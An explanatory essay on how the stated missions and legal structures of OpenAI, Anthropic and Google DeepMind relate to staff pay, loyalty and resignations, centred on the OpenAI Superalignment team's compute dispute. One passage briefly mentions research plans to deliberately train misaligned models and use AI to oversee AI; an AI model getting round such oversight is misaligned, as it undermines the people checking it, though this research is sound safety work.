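# How the stated missions of AI labs shape who leaves and where they go

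## What AI labs say they are for, and the ways staff can object

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies usually declare a purpose beyond making money, called the stated mission, in a charter, a founding legal document or a recruiting page. The mission is part of why people go to work there, and some later resign because they think the lab has stopped acting on it. The gap they see between the mission and the lab's conduct is a mission mismatch. Whether one exists is a matter of judgment, and two colleagues can disagree about whether the same decision conflicts with the mission.

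Observers also disagree about whether these resignations hold labs to account or mostly transfer know-how to competitors. Judging between these views requires knowing what the labs promised, who can enforce those promises, and what an unhappy employee can do.

### Three missions and the legal forms behind them

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its 2018 Charter said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter also made commitments on spreading the benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions. On technical leadership, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anyone who joined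 after 2018 was therefore joining a company that openly meant to build the most capable models, so capabilities research (work that makes models more capable) cannot by itself count as a betrayal of the Charter.

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the versions in OpenAI's tax filings. In 2016 OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI, distribute the benefits widely, work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It dropped the sentence about open sharing in the 2018 filing. In 2022 it wrote that its AI should "safely" benefit humanity. In the filing for 2024 it cut the statement to a single line about AGI benefiting all of humanity, removing both the safety language and the clause about financial return.

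Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the new wording, took it as a signal that profit now ranked above safety. OpenAI replied that the new wording served the same goal. OpenAI had already published the shorter mission sentence in 2018, at the head of a Charter with a whole section on safety, so the filing is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind in 2024. Ebrahim's narrower point, that it is harder to hold a board to safety if the mission does not mention it, holds up better.

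OpenAI also changed its legal form, adding a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and, after a long dispute, reorganising in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a declared public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors.

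The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a critic of the deal, called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal, because directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in safety and security decisions and the Foundation can halt the release of a model. Overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's weakens these safeguards. The Foundation is supposed to check the company, but *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, counted eleven Foundation directors in the autumn of 2026, nine of whom also sat on the company's board.

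Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has always been a public benefit corporation, and its certificate of incorporation states its purpose. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and that later versions replaced this with humanity's "long term benefit". Elsewhere Anthropic describes its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI", which emphasises safety, whereas OpenAI's mission statement emphasises benefit.

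Anthropic itself thought its legal form, the public benefit corporation, was too weak. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained in 2023 that directors of such a company may weigh the public interest, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company, who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can still change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this by saying that the Trust was an experiment and might need repair.

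Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a further counterweight. The seven founders hold, through a joint company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, though not in the election of the Trust's directors. Employees get their own class of stock, with votes on a few limited matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is right, Anthropic's staff have a formal say that most employees lack, though they can use it against the Trust only together with the founders.

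Google DeepMind, a unit of Google, has no comparable structure. DeepMind started in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another research group, Google Brain, in April 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups*, 2023). In a note to staff published on the day of the merger (Google DeepMind, 2023), chief executive Demis Hassabis spoke of solving humanity's biggest challenges, advancing science, and creating products that would improve billions of lives. He also announced a scientific board to oversee research, with members from inside the organisation. The mission on the lab's website is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and the lab's history there is largely a list of scientific results, including the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure system AlphaFold.

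An employee who thinks the unit has strayed from these words can quote them to a manager, but has no trust or foundation to appeal to. Similarly, Google's motto "Don't Be Evil" was never legally binding, even though the company put it in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). In the same article, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, argues that even a binding public benefit purpose is only really tested when keeping it becomes costly.

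### What would count as breaking a mission

All three labs say their work is meant to benefit humanity, which makes their missions sound more alike than they are. Someone who joined for safety will see a breach of the mission when managers rush a release, or give safety research (work on making AI behave as intended and on limiting harm from it) too few resources because they favour the next product. Someone who joined for broad benefit may be satisfied with the model's safety and still object that its profits, or the power it confers, go to a few people. A scientist who joined to do open research has grounds to object as soon as the lab stops publishing.

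The parts of a lab's mission can conflict. OpenAI warned in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing in future, so one researcher could see a decision to withhold research as a broken promise while a colleague saw it as consistent with the Charter. When departing staff cite "the mission", it is therefore useful to ask which part they mean.

It also matters whether anybody could check the promise. No event in a given year would plainly show that OpenAI had failed in its purpose of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity." Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that AGI has no agreed definition, that OpenAI measures it by economically valuable work and Google by cognitive tasks, and that each company's definition tends to suit its business.

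In 2023 Anthropic said that its Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Because this commitment specified a number and a deadline, employees could check whether the company was keeping it. According to the October 2026 filing, the directors whom the Trust elects make up a majority of the authorised seats.

Outsiders could only partly verify OpenAI's best-known pledge. In its Charter, the company committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it repeated the idea, saying it would merge with such an organisation even if investors got nothing. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI had stopped competing, but not whether the trigger had been met, because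 OpenAI would judge which rivals are value-aligned and how likely they are to succeed.

Pledges of this sort may be getting rarer. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* describes a 2026 restatement in which OpenAI replaced much of its "we commit" language with suggestions to the whole industry. Vaguer wording probably leaves just as many staff disappointed, but it makes it harder for them to show others that their objections are justified.

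### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for how people respond when an organisation disappoints them come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, and voice means trying to change the organisation by objecting, from inside or in public. Lowenstein (2025) illustrates the difference with a restaurant customer who gets an overcooked hamburger. Telling the waitress sends a clear message, but she may ignore it. Never coming back is more forceful, but the owner cannot tell whether the hamburger was the reason.

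For an employee, voice means a memo, an awkward question at a staff meeting, an open letter, or a report to a regulator. It carries far more information than a resignation, but it is tiring and sometimes dangerous. Since everyone gains if it works, each person is also tempted to leave it to others. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. A stated mission plausibly breeds this loyalty, because people who believe in it have a reason to stay and argue, which those who came for the salary lack.

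Hirschman argued that when leaving is easy, an organisation can lose the people most likely to press it to improve. He had studied the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though shippers could switch to trucks. The shippers who cared most about quality switched first, and they were also the ones who would have complained loudest. The same happens at a school when the most demanding parents move their children elsewhere. Hirschman (1994) wrote of voice being "fatally weakened" by the exit of an organisation's "most valuable members".

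Skilled AI researchers can find another job quickly, so the worry applies fairly strongly to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on the incentives people are under. If so, each critic who leaves shifts the majority a little further from the critics' view and leaves the next objector with fewer allies.

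The option of exit can also strengthen voice, as long as nobody uses it, because managers listen more closely to someone who might leave and would be hard to replace. Under Hirschman's theory, the option can either weaken or strengthen voice, and the theory does not predict which effect will be stronger at a given lab.

### Four kinds of departure

Employees who leave AI labs differ in how much they say publicly about their reasons, and some leave silently, publishing none. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that of about 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on AGI safety, about 16 remained, and he described the losses as "people sort of individually giving up". But he also said that he could not speak for everyone's reasoning. When employees leave silently, outsiders have to rely on second-hand explanations, often from people with views of their own.

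A public resignation is one in which the person leaving publishes their reasons. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lowenstein observes that leaving normally rules out voicing objections afterwards. Leike's post is a partial exception, since he objected publicly as he left, though he gave up any chance to press the point in internal meetings.

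Staff can also leave, or threaten to leave, as a group. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. A group is much harder to replace than one person, so the threat may succeed without anyone leaving. Other people leave to found a rival, as Anthropic's founders did. They can then try to carry out the mission as they understand it, but they also add a competitor. One departure may combine several of these forms, as when colleagues resign together, explain their reasons publicly and start a company.

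### Two accounts of what exits do

On one account, staff can hold a lab accountable by leaving. Insiders know things that regulators, customers and journalists do not, and when a well-placed researcher gives up a good job over a broken promise, outsiders learn something and the lab suffers for it. If this is right, we would expect people who leave to disclose specific facts that documents or later events confirm. We would also expect the lab to change a policy in response, or a court, legislature or regulator to intervene. The order of events matters, because a lab may have planned the change before anyone resigned. Evidence that labs carried on as before would count against this account, and evidence that safety work shrank because the people who had defended it were gone would count against it more heavily.

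The rival account is that exits mainly spread capabilities. A researcher who leaves in protest still knows how to train a frontier model, and the employers who most want that knowledge are other companies that train them. When a firm gains know-how this way without having paid to develop it, economists call it a knowledge spillover. The evidence to look for in career records is how many leavers join other frontier labs or start new ones, whether they do safety or capabilities research there, and whether the new employer then improves at the things they knew how to do. The account is weaker if most leavers go to governments, universities or nonprofits, or if competitors could have learned the same things from published papers.

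The same person may publish a damning letter about a lab in May and be training models for a competitor by August. The letter is evidence of the reasons the person wanted to give for leaving, and the new job is evidence of where their knowledge went, but neither proves why they left. People also change jobs for money, because they are exhausted, or because a friend has started a company. Any count of departures over the mission therefore needs a comparison with colleagues who left the same lab in the same months but didn't disagree with its mission.

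## How a mission attracts staff and offsets pay

People can only resign over a lab's mission if they cared about it to begin with, and one sign that they did is how much pay they gave up to work there. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Besley and Ghatak analyzed this trade-off between pay and mission at schools, hospitals, nonprofits and other employers with a purpose besides profit. They call workers who share the employer's purpose motivated agents. Their argument also covers companies, and one of their examples is the cosmetics chain The Body Shop.

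### The motivated-agent model

An employer hires a worker for a project that will either succeed or fail. Success is more likely if the worker tries harder, but the employer cannot observe effort directly. The employer therefore pays a fixed wage, w, and adds a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. A motivated worker also gets a personal benefit from success, θ (theta). This benefit is largest when the employer's mission matches the worker's own, smaller when the employer has a different mission, and zero when the employer cares only about profit.

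Let e stand for effort, measured as the probability of success it produces, and suppose that effort costs the worker e²/2. The worker's expected payoff is then

e(b + θ) + w − e²/2

which is highest when e = b + θ. A dollar of bonus and a dollar's worth of mission produce the same effort, so the employer can substitute one for the other. Putting e = b + θ back into the formula gives a payoff of (b + θ)²/2 + w. If the worker has an outside offer worth u, the employer has to match it, and solving for the bonus gives

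b = √(2(u − w)) − θ

The job market sets the first term, and θ is the discount the employer gets for its mission. This version of the formula holds when outside offers are good enough to constrain the employer, as they are for AI researchers. If pay rises elsewhere, u rises, and the employer with a mission has to pay more too. The discount stays the same size, so it covers a smaller share of the gap as rival offers grow.

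Besley and Ghatak also show that workers tend to end up with employers who share their mission, because a matched pair creates more value than a mismatched one and can always agree on a better deal. When outside offers are equal, an employer gets more effort for a smaller bonus from a worker who shares its mission.

Workers accept lower pay for a mission only as long as they believe in it. An employer may recruit people with one purpose and then pursue another, which Besley and Ghatak call "mission drift". Recruits who expect this will not accept lower pay, and those who don't expect it lose motivation when it happens. Besley and Ghatak suggest a board of trustees to safeguard the mission, which is roughly what Anthropic set up with its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

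By the same reasoning, staff have some influence even if they never threaten to leave. In one version of the model, the employer's payoff depends on the sum of what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to the worker. A change that makes success more profitable can therefore leave the employer worse off if it reduces the value of success to the worker by more. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why public bureaucracies resist innovation. At an AI lab, it would give managers a financial reason to hesitate over a lucrative product that their researchers dislike.

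### When a researcher stays and when she goes

In the full model the worker gets the mission benefit only if the project succeeds. A simpler version, in which the benefit is certain, is enough to show when somebody leaves. The worker gives each employer a score between 0 and 1 for how well it serves the mission, and has a personal weight, which is the pay she would give up each year to move from an employer scoring 0 to one scoring 1. She stays if

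home pay + weight × home score ≥ rival pay + weight × rival score

In a hypothetical example, Ana earns $1.0 million a year at a lab whose mission she scores at 0.9. A rival whose mission she scores at 0.2 offers her $1.6 million. She values a full point of mission score at $1 million a year, so she turns down the 60% raise because her current job is worth $1.9 million to her and the rival's offer is worth $1.8 million.

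Suppose her lab breaks a promise and she lowers its score. At 0.8, the two jobs are worth the same to her. At 0.7, her current job is worth $1.7 million to her, and she leaves for the rival, even though she still thinks it serves the mission far worse. She could truthfully give either the broken promise or the money as her reason for leaving.

Her colleague Ben has the same pay and offer, but a weight of $2 million. Both could also join a safety nonprofit that pays $0.3 million and scores 1.0.

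| Option | Value to Ana (weight $1m) | Value to Ben (weight $2m) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, home lab scores 0.9 | $1.9m | $2.8m |
| Stay, home lab scores 0.7 | $1.7m | $2.4m |
| Stay, home lab scores 0.6 | $1.6m | $2.2m |
| Join the rival lab | $1.8m | $2.0m |
| Join the nonprofit | $1.3m | $2.3m |

Ben is still at the lab when the score falls to 0.7, but at 0.6 he leaves for the nonprofit. The same decline in the mission led the other researcher to take their knowledge to a competitor, while Ben no longer uses his at any of the competing labs.

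Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality leave first. In this example they leave last, because the tempting alternative is worse on what they care about. If the nonprofit were the only alternative, Ben would leave long before Ana, as Hirschman feared. Who leaves first therefore depends on the other employers as well as on how far the lab has drifted from its mission.

### What workers have given up in practice

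Comparing different people's pay makes it hard to measure how much pay people give up for interesting work, because the most able tend to get more of both. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, instead compared several job offers made to the same person. Among postdoctoral biologists, the offers that gave more room for science paid less. The pattern also held among offers from employers other than universities, but it depended critically on comparing offers made to the same scientist.

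Averages also hide large differences between people. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, asked how much extra pay they would want to take an industry job that restricted publishing. Some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge wanted more compensation than those who valued it mainly for their careers. More able scientists also wanted more. This suggests that a frontier lab that stopped publishing would lose its pay discount with some researchers but not others.

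Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran experiments on workers who did not know they were taking part. In the first, 434 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, named the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute task. Some had first read about the employer's charitable giving. Burbano then drew a payment at random and gave the task only to people who had said they would accept that amount, so nobody gained by exaggerating. Workers who had read the message asked for 14.0 cents on average, against 15.8 cents for the others, a difference that was only marginally significant. The effect was clearer among workers with perfect ratings. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and reading it lowered their request by about 6 cents.

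In the second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry work at a real start-up. Those who read that the company wanted to be socially responsible bid $73 on average, 44% less than the others' average of $131. A few very high bids explain part of this gap, which shrank to about $30 when Burbano left out the extreme bids and adjusted for the bidders' characteristics.

In Burbano's follow-up survey, the workers who had lowered their price most tended to be those who took the charity message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them well. Even a selfish worker would accept lower pay for that, so the lower prices may not reflect commitment to a mission. Someone might likewise prefer a lab with a high-minded charter because they expect decent managers, even if they care little about humanity's long-term future.

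Appeals to a mission do not always attract more applicants. Robinson, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the call*, sent recruiting emails for a paid tutoring job to 15,860 students at a university in Michigan. An email that stressed the pay nearly tripled the application rate, from 0.9% to about 2.6%. An email that stressed the benefit to local children had no effect. Yet when applicants gave their main reason for applying, half said they wanted to work with children and only 2% mentioned good pay.

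Many of the students may have assumed that tutoring was unpaid until they read the email about pay, but AI researchers already know that lab jobs are paid. The difference between what motivated the students and the reasons they gave is more relevant to AI labs. Robinson and colleagues point out that applicants may not want to tell a recruiter that they came for the money. A researcher explaining a career move to colleagues or on social media has the same reason not to mention pay.

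Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much it matters that a job's mission matches the worker's preferences. Cassar found in *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* that employers could save on pay by attaching a good cause to a job, as the theory implies, but that workers whose mission matched their preferences worked no harder than workers given a mission at random. By contrast, Jeworrek (2022) reports in *Mission, Motivation, and the Active Decision to Work for a Social Cause* that, in an experiment with 246 short-term workers, those who had chosen a job with a social purpose outperformed those assigned to the same job by about half a standard deviation. Frontier lab staff have all chosen their employer, so Jeworrek's result is probably closer to their situation.

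A good cause can also make workers behave worse. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 workers and found that 24% more of them shirked when the employer introduced a social responsibility programme. To make cheating tempting, the researchers paid workers part of their wages in advance and let them avoid transcribing images by reporting them as unreadable, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. List and Momeni attribute the result to moral licensing, in which doing good in one respect makes people feel entitled to behave badly in another. A comparable effect at an AI lab would be staff excusing a rushed release because the lab's purpose is important, though the experiment did not test anything like this.

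Cassar and Meier (2020), in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, found that charitable incentives could backfire when the employer used them to get more effort. The effect was strongest among workers who did not care about the cause. If this carries over to AI labs, a lab gets less from its mission once staff see it as a recruiting device.

Together, these studies make it likely that some people accept lower pay for a purpose they share. They provide little evidence of how much pay an AI researcher would give up, since most of the experiments involved small sums and short jobs, and several concerned an employer's charity rather than the purpose of the work.

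### Meta's offers and Anthropic's refusal to match them

In 2025 Meta tested the loyalty of AI researchers at competing labs by offering them far larger sums to join a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The pay packages reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars and in some cases billions (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*).

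Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to match Meta's pay offers. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) quotes his explanation from a podcast that summer. He first argued that it would be unfair for someone to earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, happened to pick their name. He also said that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", by which he meant alignment with the mission.

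Amodei said that several Anthropic employees had turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". At least two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, reportedly left Anthropic for Meta. Sam Altman of OpenAI conceded that Meta had hired a "few great people" but said that none of OpenAI's best had accepted. Both chief executives had an interest in making these claims, and Altman could decide who counted as the best. If Altman was right, researchers at two labs with quite different missions refused Meta, which makes it harder to attribute the refusals at Anthropic to its mission in particular.

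These refusals are also hard to explain with the simple formula. With her weight of $1 million, Ana would readily accept an offer of $100 million. The formula treats every dollar as equally valuable, which is not true at these sums. A researcher who is already rich gets little out of the extra money, so a moderate attachment to the mission, the colleagues or the work can outweigh it. That is a more plausible reason for refusing than caring about the mission a hundred times as much as Ana does.

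A researcher who cared only about results could work for Meta and donate the pay to AI safety. Besley and Ghatak give two reasons why motivated workers might not do this. Donors cannot fully control how an organisation spends their money, and people may care about taking part in the work themselves as well as about the outcome.

Axios's *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that by 2026 Amodei was concerned about new recruits coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. The claim rests on one unnamed person familiar with his thinking, but the worry makes economic sense. While a lab pays less than its rivals, people who care only about money have little reason to join it. Once its shares look likely to make employees rich, lower pay no longer deters them.

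A field experiment in Zambia suggests that the danger of attracting less public-spirited staff may be smaller than it sounds. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) varied the advertisements in a national recruitment drive for health workers, with some stressing career prospects. Those advertisements attracted applicants who were less motivated to help others, but only among the less talented. The additional talented applicants were as public-spirited as the others, and they were the ones who got hired and performed better in the job. A lab that hires only from the top of a large pool might find the same. Still, shares in Anthropic would tempt greedy applicants far more than a career in rural health care, so the experiment should reassure Amodei only a little.

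How staff react when a lab breaks a promise depends partly on whom the lab recruited. In the formula, a researcher who gives the mission zero weight does not respond to a fall in the mission score. A lab full of such people would see few resignations over its mission, however badly it behaved, and would probably hear few objections.

### The departures from Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta later that year. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI along with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. Within days, at least two other researchers were reportedly leaving, one of them for OpenAI.

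A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages" to return. The researcher also mentioned frustration over Thinking Machines' unclear product direction, but said the company had recently resolved this. The researcher suspected that OpenAI also wanted to hurt Thinking Machines' fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave.

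That is one anonymous outsider's opinion, and it fits some cases better than others. Murati reportedly told staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". OpenAI's Fidji Simo, who hired him, told her staff that Zoph had told Murati he was thinking of leaving before she fired him, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. By mid-2026 he was leaving OpenAI for a second time. Axios described that departure as unexplained in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*.

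Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She said the role was harming her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors, according to Axios. Her stated reason is compatible with her destination, and neither is obviously related to a mission.

People may have left Thinking Machines for reasons other than the lack of a strong mission. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started around the goal in its name, also lost a co-founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta. Kahn and Goldman identify problems that the two young companies share. They cannot afford to pay many employees as much cash as much larger companies do, their shares are riskier, and they have less access to the chips that large experiments require. Any of these problems could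 explain the departures, even if the companies' missions were equally strong.

### Separating the mission from everything else

Shares are probably the hardest of these other motives to separate from the mission. Axios reports that some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a stock market listing. Suppose that $0.6 million of Ana's $1.0 million is in shares, and that she expects them to be worth two and a half times as much after her lab lists. Her job is then worth $1.9 million to her in money alone. She will refuse the rival's $1.6 million even if she cares nothing for the mission, and an outsider won't be able to tell from her refusal whether the mission or the shares kept her. Anthropic's staff in 2025 had both a mission and valuable unlisted shares as reasons to stay.

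Computing power is another confounder, since researchers need it for any ambitious experiment. Someone who moves to a lab with more chips may want to do better safety research, be the first to build a more capable model, or spend less time waiting for computing power. Axios also lists influence over what the lab builds, freedom to choose a technical approach, and status as motives. An executive recruiter told Axios that the moves were partly about money and partly "some ego about changing the world". Some researchers also fear that AI will soon do much of their work, which gives them a reason to seek high pay while their skills are still in demand.

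In Besley and Ghatak's full model, the worker gets the mission benefit only if the project succeeds. A researcher who wants powerful AI to turn out well may therefore prefer the lab most likely to build it first, as may one who mainly wants to be on the winning side. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the architecture behind modern language models, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced within two days of each other in June 2026 that they were leaving Google DeepMind, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic. Axios lists pay, computing power, a lab's chances of leading the field and trust in its leaders among the considerations for such researchers. The two men's destinations don't show how much each of these mattered to them.

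Anthropic's high retention rate has the same weakness as evidence. Jackson finds it especially notable because Amodei would not match Meta's salaries, but the staff also worked at a fast-growing company with a successful product. People who cared little for the mission may never have applied, or may have left early, so the employees who remain are not a fair sample of AI researchers.

Stern's method could be used to estimate what researchers gave up for a lab they believed in if they disclosed all the offers they held at one time, with the pay, shares and computing budget attached to each, but labs and researchers have good reasons to keep these details private. The next best evidence comes from times when a lab broke a commitment while its pay, chips and prospects stayed much the same, because a wave of departures then is harder to attribute to money.

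## From a broken commitment to a resignation

Resignations over a mission typically happen after a lab makes a promise, some staff come to think it is breaking that promise, and they object inside the company without success. A case is good evidence of a mission mismatch when outsiders can check every step, but they rarely can. Often nobody can point to a specific promise, or the only evidence of an objection is the word of the person who left. The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, because the company published a numerical promise and several insiders later described what the team received.

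### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. At the time, OpenAI relied on human feedback to make its models behave. People judged a model's answers, and training made the answers they preferred more likely. This method works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and Sutskever and Leike expected future systems to do work nobody could judge. They planned to build an AI roughly as good at safety research as a human researcher, and then run it with vast amounts of computing power.

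Computing power was essential to the team's research. The team wanted to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. This work needed the same kind of chips that OpenAI used to train and run its products.

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The announcement also advertised jobs and urged machine-learning researchers who had never worked on safety to switch fields, so the compute promise was part of what OpenAI offered recruits.

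That promise is hard to convert into a number of chips. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. The team ended after about ten months, in May 2024, and how much of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was due by then depends heavily on which schedule it meant.

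| Reading of the promise | Units due in the first year | Units due after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20 | about 17 |
| 5% in every year | 5 | about 4 |
| 1% in the first year, most of the total in the fourth | 1 | just under 1 |

OpenAI also based its pledge on the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and its total later tripled to 300, a grant of 20 units would have been less than 7% of what it had. The company dedicated the computing power to the problem rather than to the team alone and said it expected "many teams" to contribute, so it could have counted safety work done outside the team toward the pledge.

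### What the team received

About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. It drew on OpenAI's regular computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn.

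The team did produce some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the promise is read. If the company owed 20% every year, it clearly did. If it owed 5% a year, the sources' statement that the team was nowhere near 20% is weaker evidence of a breach than it seems, because only about 4 of the 100 units were due by May 2024. If it meant to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, it may have owed almost nothing yet. But OpenAI dissolved the team with more than three years to go, so the team could never receive the later instalments. The refused requests also count against the company on any reading, since managers who planned to keep the promise later could have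 told the team so.

OpenAI therefore probably failed to do what the team's members reasonably expected, but it is much less certain how far it fell short of the literal promise. Kahn's sources were all anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI could have answered them with figures but did not respond to his request for comment.

### From refused requests to resignations

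The team usually exercised voice by asking for chips. Sutskever, a co-founder with a board seat, had a stronger form of voice, and in November 2023 he voted with other directors to dismiss Sam Altman. Kahn does not report that computing power was a reason for that vote. When the staff revolted and Altman returned, Sutskever lost his seat. He never came back to work at OpenAI, though he remained formally employed until the following May.

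Kahn's sources said the team had thereby lost the only member with enough political capital to win arguments over computing power. Five of them said access got worse after November. Another disputed this, saying the team had struggled for chips from the beginning. If that person is right, Altman's victory did not cause the shortage, although it removed the person best placed to end it. Hirschman's worry about exit already applied months before anyone resigned, because the team's most influential advocate had stopped arguing for it.

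Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024. Leike followed the same day, posting "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024), but did not explain why publicly until Friday. Besides his remark about shiny products, he wrote then that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Although he had given up on changing OpenAI from inside, he ended by telling the colleagues he was leaving that he believed they could "ship" the cultural change it needed, as another Fortune article (2024) reported.

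Sutskever, by contrast, wrote in his public farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial, and he did not mention a shortage of chips. About a month later he founded Safe Superintelligence. The team's two leaders left on the same day after the same shortage, but they gave the public nearly opposite impressions of OpenAI. Anyone who read only Sutskever's statement would not have counted his exit as a mission mismatch.

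Money is a poor explanation for the timing of either departure, because there is no sign that OpenAI's pay or prospects got worse that spring. Defeat in an internal power struggle is more plausible, since Sutskever had lost one outright and Leike had lost his main ally. But that explanation is compatible with their leaving over the broken commitment. People fight over resources because they care what the resources are for, and when they lose, they learn that further objections will probably fail too.

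After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him, wrote that "we need to keep elevating our safety work", and said that OpenAI would focus more on rigorously testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. That strategy is coherent, and some safety researchers would prefer it, but it differs from the one for which OpenAI had promised the computing power ten months earlier.

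### Kokotajlo's account and the count of safety staff

Daniel Kokotajlo had left the month before. He told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in OpenAI's leaders and doubted that they would handle AGI responsibly. In his interview with Goldman, he said his doubts began before the boardroom crisis of November 2023, and that he was already thinking of leaving then. When three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, "that sort of sealed the deal", though he admitted that he had not seen what went on behind the scenes. He later regretted having waited.

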